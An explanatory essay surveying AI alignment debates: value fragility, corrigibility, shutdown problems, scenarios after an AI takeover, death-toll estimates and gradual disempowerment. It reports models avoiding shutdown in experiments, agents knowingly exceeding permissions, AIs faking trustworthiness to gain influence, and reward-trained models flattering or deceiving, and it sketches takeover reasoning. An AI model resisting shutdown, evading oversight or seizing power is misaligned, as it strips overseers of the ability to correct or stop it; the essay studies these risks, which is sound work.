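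A stricter guarantee would prevent disaster. If an AI never misjudges any outcome by more than some amount *ε*, it can overrate the outcome it chooses by at most *ε* and underrate the outcome people like best by at most *ε*, so people lose at most 2*ε*. In *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?*, a less technical account of the work, Cross accepts that such a condition rules out the worst cases but doubts that anyone could enforce it. Developers would have to check every possible outcome, including ones that nobody has imagined.

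*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an AI whose goal leaves out some of what people care about. Under certain conditions, optimising that goal indefinitely makes people worse off without limit. The results are better when people can update the goal over time, so keeping the ability to correct an AI may be more realistic than getting its values right at the start.

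### Would people pass the same test?

If tiny differences in values are enough to cause disaster, people may be unsafe to one another too. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith mentions friends who would be content with endlessly repeated bliss, or with life in an experience machine. By Yudkowsky's standard, these friends are more or less paperclip maximisers. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians want to prevent suffering. The two groups agree about most everyday choices, but given unlimited power, one might fill the universe with bliss and the other might prefer it empty.

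One possible conclusion is that value fragility is exaggerated, and another is that no person or machine should have that much unchecked power. Carlsmith thinks many people with such power would produce a far better outcome than a world full of paperclips, though he is wary of assuming that everyone's values would converge if they reflected for long enough. Comparing AIs with people doesn't show that AI is safe, since AIs differ from people much more than people differ from one another. But it does mean that anyone arguing for fragility has to explain which differences matter, not just show that differences exist.

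Many people expect a balance of power to help, but Carlsmith says he hasn't yet seen a strong account of why it would. The example provides one. If one AI slightly prefers comfort, another slightly prefers freedom and each controls half the resources, the result is an even split between comfort and freedom. But if both slightly prefer comfort, people get no freedom. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar preferences, so AIs from different companies might make the same mistake.

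### Whether cleverer systems simplify their goals

An AI that starts with a fairly human mixture of values might not keep it. In *Value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes how an agent can come to see its old values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. For example, some people begin with ordinary moral intuitions and become utilitarians who care mainly about total welfare. Scientists did something similar with beliefs when they came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of relativity.

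An early advanced AI might value honesty and obedience but also curiosity, access to more tools and appearing trustworthy. Ngo expects such a system to behave acceptably at first, because extreme misconduct would conflict with many of its values. Later, its curiosity and its liking for tools might merge into a desire for power over the world. Or its wishes for emotional connection and to appear trustworthy might merge into a desire for influence over people. It might go on being as helpful as before, but only as a means to its new goal.

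Merging values can also have good results, such as general benevolence. A shorter description doesn't always mean a different goal. A system that replaced a list of forbidden tricks with the single rule "don't deceive people" could still refuse exactly the same things. The danger comes from goals that don't fit the new way of thinking. A sailor who wants to reach the edge of the Earth and learns that it is round has to choose a new goal, and the old one doesn't determine which.

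Ngo doubts that this process would end in anything as simple as squiggles. An agent that wants to preserve its current values has a reason to resist such a change, and AIs may need to compress their goals less than people do because they are less limited in size than human brains. A mind that already uses high-level concepts could also represent "maximise human flourishing" or "maximise power" about as easily as a molecular shape. People systematise some values much more than others, and few feel any need to derive their tastes in food from a single principle.

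Larger models' choices fit a utility function better, which shows that they are more consistent. It doesn't show that the models' values are simpler, because a consistent utility function can have thousands of unrelated parts. The logarithmic curves that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to models' choices about lives are mildly reassuring, because they flatten as the number of lives grows. In the comfort-and-freedom example, an AI that maximised ln(*x*) + 0.9 ln(*y*) would leave people with 49.9 out of a possible 50. If future systems act on values with this shape, moderate errors in the weights may do little harm.

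A system with mixed values may still have some that are unbounded. Suppose it has twenty modest goals and also seeks unlimited computing power. Once it has met the twenty, it will use all its remaining resources to get more computing power.

### Where the desire for power would come from

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with a huge mix of preferences will probably have at least one that is open-ended, meaning it can never be fully satisfied, and so will always benefit from a little more matter and energy. This is plausible because the more preferences an AI has, the more likely it is that at least one is open-ended. To use invented numbers, if an AI has 100 independent preferences and each has a 5% chance of being open-ended, the chance that at least one is open-ended is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. With only three preferences, it is about 14%.

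Carlsmith questions the assumption that an AI will have so many separate drives, since it might, for example, care only about something like reward. He takes more seriously the possibility that companies will make AIs ambitious on purpose, because they want systems that pursue difficult projects for months or years. MIRI goes further and argues that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same as pursuing goals.

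But a business that wants good results over ten years doesn't need an AI that cares about the next billion years. Many useful jobs, such as watching other AIs for suspicious behaviour, need very little long-term ambition. Carlsmith also suggests that an AI could work towards a distant result because its instructions require it, without caring about the result for its own sake, and would stop if the instructions changed.

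The third step of the book's argument also assumes that takeover would be easy. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may not pursue self-preservation even if it is useful for a goal, because the agent may have other goals that count against it. A catastrophe would defeat many goals, including any concern for human welfare. MIRI's case is clearly strongest if AI goes from weak to overwhelming before anyone can learn from what happens in between. In a discussion of MIRI's *The Problem*, one reader guessed that takeover would be about three times less likely if people had three years to work with near-human AIs before superintelligence arrived.

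### Corrigible AI and sovereign AI

In his main reply to the case for fragility, Carlsmith grants that an AI with slightly wrong long-term goals would create a nearly worthless world if it optimised for them hard enough. But he denies that developers need to build such an AI.

A sovereign AI is one that people trust to shape the future according to its own values, without accepting correction. By Yudkowsky's standard, it should want exactly what people would want after idealised reflection. A corrigible AI may have imperfect values, but it accepts correction and shutdown. Carlsmith wants developers to aim for AIs that are close to corrigible, in that they follow instructions and don't go rogue, meaning they don't seize power or resist their operators' control.

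Even perfect long-term values wouldn't make an AI corrigible, and they can make it harder to keep people in control. An AI that wanted the best possible future might well conclude that quarrelling, fallible people were unlikely to achieve it, and take over for their benefit. The future might be excellent, but people would no longer be able to refuse or reverse the AI's decisions.

In Carlsmith's account, whether an AI goes rogue depends on its opportunities and on four features of its motives. *Satisfaction* is how content it is with the best option that keeps to the rules. *Inhibition* is how much it objects to the means of going rogue, such as lying. *Failure aversion* is how much it wants to avoid the consequences of a failed attempt. *Ambition* is how much it wants the power that success would bring.

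A simple formula, which isn't Carlsmith's, shows how these combine. The AI attempts a takeover if

*pW* + (1 − *p*)*L* − *I* > *S*

where *p* is its chance of success, *W* and *L* are the values it places on success and failure, *I* is its inhibition and *S* is the value of its best permitted option. Suppose that *S* is 99, *W* is 100 and *L* is 0. An AI with no inhibition would make the attempt only if its chance of success was above 99%. If its inhibition were 2, it would refuse even if success were certain.

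Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Carlsmith about small amounts of ambition because they have different systems in mind. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that is almost certain to succeed and has so many routes to power that it can avoid any it objects to, so even a small gain is enough reason for it to take power. Carlsmith is thinking mainly of less capable systems that could fail, and that people can partly restrain by limiting their access to computers, money and other resources.

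Developers could also try to give an AI the small things it wants so that it need not do anything subversive to get them, as Redwood Research proposes in *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*. The essay acknowledges that this could backfire, in the same way that people who no longer struggle for food have more time to organise a rebellion. If an AI mainly wants to disempower its developers, giving it everything else it wants may only free it to concentrate on that.

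### Rules that don't need to be perfect

Inhibition matters most to Carlsmith's proposal. He wants AIs to reject rogue actions because of what the actions are, much as an honest person refuses to lie. Such a person would refuse to tell one lie now even to avoid telling five later, because they aren't trying to minimise the number of lies in the world. An AI with a similar attitude to instructions would accept a shutdown order even though it couldn't follow any instructions afterwards.

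Carlsmith expects this kind of motive to tolerate errors better than long-term goals do. He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty in training but differs in some unusual cases. That AI might still refuse to deceive people in every dangerous situation it actually meets, just as two honest people can disagree about strange hypothetical cases without either becoming dishonest. He suggests that a slightly odd concept of a cat similarly does less harm in a program that recognises photos of cats than in one that has to create the most cat-like image possible.

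The comfort-and-freedom example supports him. Suppose the AI that maximises *x* + 0.9*y* also refuses to let freedom fall below 30 units. It chooses 70 units of comfort and 30 of freedom, and people get 45.8 instead of nothing. If training set the limit slightly wrong, at 25, they would get 43.3. The error does only modest damage because the AI isn't trying to push freedom as high or as low as it can for its own sake.

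Carlsmith concludes that defenders of the book need an argument that corrigibility is fragile, and he hasn't seen one. They would have to show that slightly wrong rules probably lead to a dangerous grab for power, even if they produce the same behaviour in training as the right ones. His objection is a strong reply to the claim that only perfection is safe, but it doesn't establish that developers know how to give an AI rules it will reliably follow, or that the rules would keep working as the AI became more capable.

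### Ways round the rules

An AI that respects a rule can still look for a harmful action that the rule doesn't cover. Researchers call this the nearest unblocked neighbour problem. In the example, the AI might satisfy its rule with 30 units of whatever is easiest to provide that counts as freedom, such as an endless choice of entertainment. If people don't regard that as freedom, they again have none. The more routes to power an AI has, the less it helps to block any one of them. Human-like rules have the same weakness, because a clever agent might find an honest, law-abiding way to take over the world.

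It is also hard to give the rules the right weight. If an AI's aversion to lying is too weak, it will lie when it has enough to gain. If the rule is absolute, the AI may become obsessed with removing every tiny risk of saying something false, and get nothing else done. Carlsmith therefore favours strong but finite weights. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) does nearly the opposite and ranks five objectives in strict order of priority. Deference to people comes first, followed by keeping the off switch available, honesty, low impact and finally the task itself. This makes the priorities clear, but a strict ordering risks causing the obsession that worries Carlsmith.

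A rule such as "never lie" can also stop working when an AI's understanding changes. If the AI adopts a very different way of describing the world, its old concept of lying may no longer apply to the same acts. And an AI that never lies could build another AI that does, unless its values also cover the systems it creates.

A reader who replied to Carlsmith's essay sees a more basic problem. People keep to their principles partly because they care about what kind of person they are, whereas AI training mostly rewards getting results. The reader expects rules to end up as superficial constraints on a system that is really pursuing its task, and notes that "corrigibility" originally meant a design in which the rules and the task don't conflict. The experiments in which ethical reasoning changed a model's behaviour in new situations give some reason to doubt that prediction. But those models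 had much less to gain from finding a loophole than a system that works on a hard project for months.

### Can an AI want to complete its task and still accept shutdown?

Some mathematical work suggests that it is hard to design an agent that pursues goals and still lets people decide when to shut it down. The philosopher Elliott Thornley considered an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, press it or prevent anyone from pressing it. Under several assumptions about rational choice, the agent will prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome it expects from staying on, and will press the button itself if it prefers the outcome it expects from shutdown.

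One of the theorem's assumptions is that the agent cares only about results, so it doesn't mind interfering with the button. An AI with Carlsmith's kind of inhibition does mind, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Thorstad makes a related point with the example of a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it, but drops it when asked. Its preference depends on the request, and an AI's preference for staying on could also depend on what it is asked to do.

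Other designs try to remove the conflict. In the Off-Switch Game (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017), an AI tries to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. It accepts shutdown because the person's decision is evidence of what they want. Carlsmith notes that the AI may stop accepting shutdown once it is no longer uncertain, or may have a reason to find out what people want by unwelcome means, such as scanning their brains. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a method for changing any goal so that the AI accepts updates to it, even if the AI doesn't already want to serve people.

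Experimental results are mixed. Thorstad discusses a study in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. After an instruction to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only after an instruction that shutdown had priority over everything else. When researchers at Google DeepMind also explained how the models should shut themselves down, the three models they tested completely stopped resisting.

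Thorstad reasonably concludes that unclear instructions caused much of the resistance to shutdown, and that one harmless task is weak evidence about catastrophes. He also warns that many proposed safeguards carry a "safety tax", because they make systems less useful. He wrote this in June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The agents in that attack weren't resisting shutdown, but they often recognised that they were exceeding their permissions, so clearer instructions might not have stopped them.

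Strange motives make all of this harder, though not hopeless. Developers who know that an AI understands honesty as people do can make a fair guess about how it will behave in a new situation. If it cares instead about schmonesty, a concept close to honesty but not the same, they have to discover the differences by testing, and they can't safely test how an AI behaves when it has a real chance to take over. Carlsmith says that if AIs are smarter than people and have alien drives, relying on them to refuse power is extremely dangerous. He hopes people will need to rely on such refusals mainly from AIs of intermediate ability, which they can still restrain, and can use those AIs' work to find a more predictable way to build later ones.

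## What a misaligned AI with partly human values might do with people

If these safeguards fail, an AI with partly human values could gain so much power that nobody can stop it. The paperclip maximiser would be a poor guide to what happens next, because this AI might want something from people or for them. The five cases below are simplified, and a real system could combine several of them. They start after the AI has taken control, so they leave out anyone who dies during the takeover.

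### Approval on the cheap

An AI might value the signs that people are content without valuing what normally makes them content. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls this perverse instantiation: a system achieves its stated goal in a way its designers never imagined and would hate. The philosopher John Danaher, writing for IEET, a technology ethics institute, follows one of Bostrom's examples through several attempts to fix the goal. An AI told to make people smile could paralyse their faces in a permanent grin. If the programmers forbid it to touch facial muscles, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they ask for happiness instead, it could put electrodes in people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. The AI may know exactly what the programmers meant, and could use that knowledge to behave as they hope until they can no longer interfere.

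Danaher notes that critics such as Richard Loosemore think the examples assume a style of AI that nobody has to build. Developers don't give language models a one-sentence goal, but they do train them partly on people's ratings, which are signs of approval that can be easy to earn. Goethe-Institut's *Artificial empathy* reports that researchers at UC Berkeley warn that models trained to get positive feedback may resort to flattery and deception, or even encourage people to harm themselves. An all-powerful system of this kind might surround everyone with praise and good news instead of using electrodes.

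People would stay alive and feel content, and nearly all of them would say in a survey that they were satisfied, but they would feel this way however their lives were going. They would fail all four tests of control even if the AI never forbade anything, because people who are always content have no reason to ask what it is doing or to refuse, correct or reverse it.

Limiting the goal might not help. In *Superintelligence 12*, notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, Katja Grace summarises his argument that an AI that only has to make ten paperclips can never be certain it has succeeded, so it may keep gathering resources to check. An AI that wanted every living person to be content could similarly monitor people ever more closely to check that they were. If an AI valued its own reward signal instead of people's approval, it could take control of the signal directly and would then no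 longer need people.

### Company that is easier to please

Another AI might value something like good conversation, perhaps because interesting questions and grateful replies tended to come with high ratings in training. People get tired, repeat themselves and bring up dull subjects. Suppose someone talks to the AI for two hours a day and is good company half the time. That person supplies one hour of good conversation a day, while a partner the AI designed for itself could supply 24. If both take the same resources to run, the AI gets 24 times as much of what it values by replacing people.

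Soares similarly argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a capable enough AI would take people apart once it could turn their atoms into better trading partners. He thinks this hasn't happened to cows partly because nobody can yet rearrange a cow into something more useful. Horses lost most of their economic use, but some people like having them around. According to *Varieties of doom*, an essay on the ways AI could turn out badly, the United States had 6.7 million horses in 2023, about a quarter of the peak around 1920.

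Whether being liked would protect people depends on what the AI likes about them. In the discussion under another of Soares's posts, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that somebody who likes the look of cows might be happier with cow-shaped objects, while somebody who cares about actual cows wants the cows to get what they want. Similarly, a taste for good conversation would not by itself give an AI a reason to keep the particular people who exist. Another participant expected that an AI with some concern for human-like things would measure them against an exaggerated ideal of a human, which real people would probably fall short of.

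In this case, people might die out, or survive only in a form the AI had designed to be agreeable. Either way, they would have no say in what happened afterwards. Some would still see value in such a future. *Varieties of doom* suggests that if a successor species close to us in temperament killed us and colonised the universe, the result could still have 70% of the value of a universe that people colonised, though bringing this about deliberately would be an atrocity.

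### Protection without permission

An AI might sincerely want people to be safe and well but give little weight to their choices. Grace mentions an early fictional example, Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), in which robots meant to protect people from harm stop them from doing almost anything risky. *Varieties of doom* discusses a later novella, *Friendship Is Optimal*, in which a superintelligence called CelestAI has to satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies". It copies their minds into a virtual world and creates a circle of friends for each of them. These friends are full persons, but they exist only to suit that one inhabitant. The essay describes people in this kind of future playing increasingly elaborate games, largely to forget that they have no destiny outside the machine's care.

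People would keep their lives, health, comfort and company, but lose the freedom to take any risk that the AI considered unwise. If the AI were honest, it could explain all its decisions, and people might understand them. But they could refuse a decision only when refusing was harmless, and they couldn't correct the AI, because a mistaken correction might put somebody in danger.

Reversal would be harder still if the AI also protected the moral views it had learned in training. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine such an AI in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book. It keeps governing by the values of the 2020s, even as people grow wiser over tens of thousands of years and find those values constraining.

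People living under the guardian would find this failure hard to recognise, because the guardian could defend each decision separately and would often be right. A friend who takes away a drunk driver's keys also overrides a choice, but the driver can argue about it the next morning and find other friends, which people under the guardian might be unable to do.

### Ambition and spite

An AI that learns from human writing might pick up human vices. In the discussion of *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, one participant asked why an AI with a tiny concern for the weak wouldn't also have an equally tiny desire to see its enemies suffer or to exercise arbitrary power. The participant thought it might be better for such an AI to kill everyone than to act on all of these values.

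Steven Pinker, in a passage that Grace quotes, objects that stories about domineering machines project a "parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He argues that tyrants are a product of natural selection in one species of primate, and that intelligence doesn't by itself create a desire to rule. He is right about intelligence, and the orthogonality thesis implies the same. But language models could acquire such motives from their training text, which is full of tyrants and grudges. In the emergent misalignment experiments, training on insecure code was enough to bring out a character that talked of taking over the world.

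A superintelligence may not keep motives like these. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt argues that an AI that reflected on its values would probably settle on aims less specific than doing particular things to the people who happen to be alive. He gives only an 8% chance that an AI that had taken over would cause mass deaths because it actively wanted to kill people or change them beyond recognition.

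An ambitious AI that wanted obedience or admiration would need subjects, so it would probably keep people alive and give them as much freedom as it took to make their admiration worth having. A resentful AI might also keep people alive, but their lives could be worse than death. People could understand either AI's motives, which would be familiar from history and from their own families. But they couldn't refuse, correct or reverse what it did, and an AI that enjoyed power might treat any attempt to do so as a provocation.

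### A reserve for people

Finally, an AI might care slightly about people while pursuing aims that have nothing to do with them, as a mining company might fence off a pond of rare newts. It would leave people a reserve and take nearly everything else.

The reserve could take very different forms. Greenblatt thinks preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the resources an AI could eventually reach. Keeping people alive in shelters while the AI boiled the oceans would take less. Keeping them only as copies running on computers might take about a trillionth. The reserve would also need guards, because its inhabitants might build a rival AI. In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, one participant pointed out that even several superintelligent guards for every person would take very few resources.

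People inside the fence might run their own schools, courts and elections, and pass all four tests for the decisions they made there. But they would have no say over where the fence stood or whether the AI's regard for them lasted.

| What the AI values | What people keep | What people lose | Control that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of contentment | Life and pleasant feelings | Any link between feelings and facts | None, and no wish for any |
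| Good company | Little or nothing | Their place in the world | None |
| People's safety | Life, health, comfort | Freedom to take risks or change the rules | Understanding, and refusal in harmless matters |
| Power or revenge | Probably life | Freedom and security | Understanding of its motives |
| Something else, with slight regard for people | A reserve | Everything outside it | Possibly all four kinds, but only inside |

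None of the five lets people correct the AI itself. If it accepted correction, people could ask for their power back.

### What it would cost to spare people

Researchers disagree about whether an AI with a slight regard for people would keep them in a reserve. Soares starts with an AI that is wholly indifferent to people. It would use Earth's plants and animals as fuel, and if it also captured the sun's energy, whatever was left would freeze. Greenblatt agrees that a totally indifferent AI would kill everyone.

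Christiano replied that AIs are unlikely to be so indifferent, and that sparing people would take only a tiny share of an AI's resources. He estimated that killing them would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources. Most of that gain would come from not having to keep the Earth habitable while it built its industry, since he thought doing so would delay the AI by something more like a month than a year. If an AI valued sparing people at a millionth of everything it could achieve, and sparing them took a billionth, it would value their survival 1,000 times more than what it gave up. People act on much weaker concerns. Christiano reckoned that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that most societies would pay more than that to treat fictional characters well or to respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

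But billions of galaxies are within reach, so leaving people even a billionth of the total could mean giving up several galaxies. An AI that always wants more of something would do this only if it valued people more than several galaxies' worth of that thing. If each extra galaxy mattered less to it than the one before, losing a few would matter little to it.

The other uncertainty is whether AIs would have any such regard. As Christiano describes Yudkowsky's view, human kindness depends on so many accidents, such as our ancestors' need to trade favours and our use of empathy to predict one another, that machine learning has almost no chance of reproducing it. Christiano found this unconvincing. In Soares's summary of the opposing argument, people are the only intelligent minds anyone has observed, and they turned out somewhat kind, so one might start with a 50% chance that other minds would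 too. The accidents of human history might lower this to 10%, but not to 0.1%. One example is weak evidence, but it makes it hard to justify near-certainty that AIs would lack kindness.

### Caring in the right way

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that people could do badly even if an AI cared about them slightly. In the supplement, they distinguish an AI that has only some human values from one that has all of them but gives them little weight. The second AI might leave a small share of the universe to people who were free and flourishing. But an AI with only a rough concern for people getting what they want could interpret that concern in many ways.

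Yudkowsky and Soares give several examples to illustrate how few of the values an AI might have would turn out well for people, though they expect reality to be stranger. An AI might grant every wish within some energy budget until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might satisfy people's spite as readily as their love. It might count every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematodes, which outnumber all other animals. Or it might copy everybody into a simulation and leave them alone there, where the first to master the system could become permanent dictators.

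They also expect an AI's preferences to distort one another, as people's do. Someone who loves nature, given enough power, would probably not preserve it exactly as it is, and might get rid of mosquitoes that kill children or give anaesthetics to animals that larvae eat alive. Similarly, an AI that was fond of people might want to change them.

Even if sparing people takes few resources, an AI might still change them. Christiano's calculation compares a world with people to one that uses their resources for something else, but edited people would need no more resources than the originals and might suit the AI better. Changing people against their will would defeat the AI's purpose if it cares about what they want, but not if it only wants people to exist.

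Soares doubts that even people care about other creatures in this way. He wrote that he might pay five dollars to give all fish what they want, but not if the same money could help them develop until they learned the meaning of friendship. His example shows how easily a well-meaning person would alter another species, though fish, unlike people, can't object. Christiano replied that an ordinary kind person will try another way of helping creatures if they really dislike the first. He denied that avoiding help as bad as murder takes a rare and precise form of caring.

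Soares and Christiano disagree less than their tone suggests. In the earlier discussion, Soares called it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans, but he didn't count it as survival if the AI replaced people with an optimised imitation. Christiano thought an AI takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether an AI that cared slightly would keep people in a reserve or replace them with beings it preferred.

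### Estimates of the death toll

If misaligned AIs take over, Greenblatt expects about half the people then alive to die, on average, and puts the chance of human extinction at 25%.

He thinks there is an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. The motive might come from their own values, or from others who would reward them for it, such as aliens they met later. He gives a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, because the AIs were impatient, were racing one another or never got round to such a minor priority. This leaves 0.85 × 0.8, or roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. After some adjustments, he puts the chance of extinction through industrial expansion at 15%. He adds 4% for AIs that actively want to kill or transform people and 5% for the takeover itself, which gives roughly 25%. Even if humanity survives,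 he expects about 35% of people to die:

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative. In an older comment he gave a 50% chance that a misaligned AI that took over would kill more than 99% of people, which he later lowered to about 20%. He put the chance that AIs would care about people even a little at 85%, but a reader who found his reasoning sensible put it at no more than 10–15%. The reader argued that training good enough to make an AI care about people would probably have prevented the takeover. This is a serious objection, because a takeover would be evidence that training had gone badly. It is weaker if the AI's regard for people is crude or accidental, because that wouldn't require training to have gone well.

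Greenblatt says that even people who survive in these estimates would be disempowered. He also counts some forced changes as deaths, for example if an AI rewired everyone's brain to approve of it, so he might well count the people with electrodes in Bostrom's example as dead.

An AI's slight care for people also protects them less when several AIs are fighting one another. Christiano considers such a war the most likely way for humanity to die after a takeover. An AI without rivals loses almost nothing by waiting a few days to spare people, but in a war those days could decide who wins. A balance of power among AIs might therefore be more dangerous for people, even if it stops any one AI from imposing its values.

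### Agents that respect boundaries

People might also be safe from an AI that wasn't especially fond of them but respected limits on what it may do to others. In an essay on being "nicer than Clippy", a nickname for the paperclip maximiser, Carlsmith argues that human ethics is about more than what to fill the universe with. Like the paperclip maximiser, a utilitarian who wanted to turn all matter into pleasure would have a reason to kill everyone, since human bodies are an inefficient way of producing pleasure. Ordinarily decent people don't treat others as raw material, even when they have the power to and dislike what the others want.

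Carlsmith imagines a sect of people who love paperclips. They are kind and scrupulously law-abiding, and they fill their garages with boxes of paperclips bought with their own money. A liberal society would treat this as a hobby, like collecting stamps. If the sect were cleverer and better organised than everyone else, it could come to own most of the economy through honest work. Its members would still respect everyone's rights, and other people would live as they pleased on property that is ample by today's standards, but most of the universe would become paperclips. Carlsmith would consider this a catastrophic waste, but he thinks it is a very different kind of wrong from killing people and taking what they have.

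He stresses that he isn't predicting that misaligned AIs will be like this. But one commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* thinks that AIs with messy values, loosely based on human culture, would tend to respect the boundaries of any creature that matters morally. Such an AI wouldn't create people if there were none, but it would leave existing people alone, and would do the same for octopuses with a civilisation. It would therefore have no reason to replace people with better company. It also wouldn't need to know what makes a human life go well, so respect for boundaries might be easier to achieve than the right kind of care.

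The rule still depends on concepts that might change. A participant in the discussion of *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* expected concepts like "existing", "weak" and "preferences" to turn out to be confused once a mind understood the world better, and expected that a rule built on them wouldn't survive. Another replied that an AI with any kindness would foresee this and steer its own development to stay recognisably kind. That seems reasonable if the AI changes slowly enough to notice what it is losing.

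Even an AI that reliably respects boundaries might make exceptions. Carlsmith accepts that it can be right to cross a boundary to stop abuse or genocide on the other side. He notes that when Yudkowsky wants people to imagine taking over an alien world, he gives the aliens something like factory farms. An AI with the same ethics might intervene to stop our factory farming. Even if it were right about the animals, people would have lost the power to refuse.

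A more optimistic view is that people could do well even if AIs shared none of our goals, as long as both sides gained from trade and obeyed the same laws. A paperclip maximiser could take a job and spend its wages on paperclips. AIs might also protect the property of people who could no longer compete, because the AIs would want the same protection when newer models made them obsolete. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a similar future in which people live off their early investments in a world of faster minds. *Varieties of doom* doubts that such minds would let people keep a large share of the capital once every decision people made with it was a mistake by the new economy's standards.

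Trade and law protect people best while people still have something to offer or some power to enforce an agreement. Carlsmith observes that in the world Yudkowsky describes, a boundary holds only because of hard power or ethics. Once an AI has decisive power, only its ethics protect people. Before then, people still have some hard power, but they could lose it without any AI breaking a rule, just as Carlsmith's paperclip lovers come to dominate the economy and politics legally.

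## How people could lose control gradually, without a single AI takeover

People could lose control of their future even if no AI seized power. Companies, officials and voters might hand decisions to AI one after another, each for a sensible reason, until they could no longer take them back. Researchers disagree about whether this could happen with well-behaved AI, and whether it would leave everyone powerless or only most people.

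### Good numbers, bad results

Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, describes two failures that he considers more realistic than a malicious AI taking its creators by surprise. The slow one arises because some goals are easier to measure than others. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. But trial and error won't show whether voting for Alice would help create the kind of society Bob wants, because judging that requires an understanding of politics and of Bob.

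Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so society would get much better at reaching measurable goals than other goals. For example, the bosses of a police force might judge it by the number of complaints and by how safe people say they feel. Better policing improves both figures at first. After the easy improvements, an AI that optimises the figures may hide the force's failures and discourage complaints because that is easier than improving policing further. Similarly, investors might own shares in increasingly profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, while their advisers merely convince them that they are succeeding.

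People would notice some of these problems and choose better measures. Christiano expects this to work for a while, until the system is too complicated for people to repair. They would then need AI to make the repairs, and would again have to judge it by something measurable. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really would get richer for a time. A country that slowed down would quickly fall behind its rivals.

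### Failing together

The other failure is sudden. Training tries out a huge number of ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence will also score well if it understands that good scores lead to influence. More testing may not expose it, because looking trustworthy is its best way to gain influence. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems, but he finds it very plausible that it would by default. But training changes a system gradually, so the system might acquire roughly the right goals before it is sophisticated enough to fake them.

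Influence-seeking systems would mostly make themselves useful while society ran normally. This becomes dangerous once people depend on automation so heavily that they couldn't recover if many systems failed together. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 essential services each rely on an AI with a 5% chance of failing in a severe crisis. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 20 fail is about 1 in 10²⁶. If the services all use copies of one model, and the copies fail for the same reason, the chance is 5%. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face used copies of one model.

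A war or a cyberattack might set off such a failure. Systems that had behaved well to gain influence would then gain more by controlling what happened next than by continuing to behave well. The failure might also happen without a visible disaster. Military leaders might give an order one day and find that their automated forces ignore it.

Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, objected in the comments that Christiano's wording misleads readers. The news site Vox had summarised the slow failure as humans becoming irrelevant, apparently without robot armies. Shulman expected both stories to end with AI systems controlling military force that people couldn't overcome even if they united. Christiano agreed about the sudden failure and accepted that he had described the end state poorly. In the slow failure, he expected that developers would for some time keep AIs from openly killing people,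 while things went wrong in ways too complicated for people to see. But he expected a robot takeover to follow, perhaps within about a year.

Shulman doubted that the slow failure could remain partial. People with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the damage. If they had already lost the power to do that, they would go on to lose almost everything.

### Why institutions serve people

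Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control even if no AI sought power in a coordinated way. Their argument has six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well, but this isn't automatic.
2. People keep these systems on course partly by deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
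3. As AI replaces that work and thought, people's deliberate influence weakens too.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AIs may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble in one system makes trouble in the others worse, for example when companies use their wealth to shape laws.
6. If the systems drift away from human interests together, people will end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and might eventually be unable to keep themselves alive.

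The claim about human work matters most because no known modern society could do without that work. Even a dictator needs people to grow food, pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. If enough of them refuse, the government falls. Machines that did all these jobs would remove this limit on the government's power, even if no law changed.

The closest parallel is the rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil and so depends less on its citizens' work. The position paper *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments that lived off taxes on AI would similarly lose their incentive to look after people. It recommends passing such taxes before that happens. The paper overstates the parallel when it says that most citizens of countries like Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, since both countries are fairly rich and spend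 heavily on their citizens. But citizens of both countries can live comfortably and still have little say in government, because they can't vote their rulers out.

Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and it kept them. That is encouraging, although Norway has always depended on its people's work.

### A strike that changes nothing

Suppose a country's haulage companies replace their lorry drivers with AI. The drivers lose their wages and their power to strike. They rarely used that power, but companies and ministers had to negotiate with them because a strike could have emptied the supermarkets within days. No company can afford to keep employing its drivers out of kindness, because it would have to charge more than its rivals.

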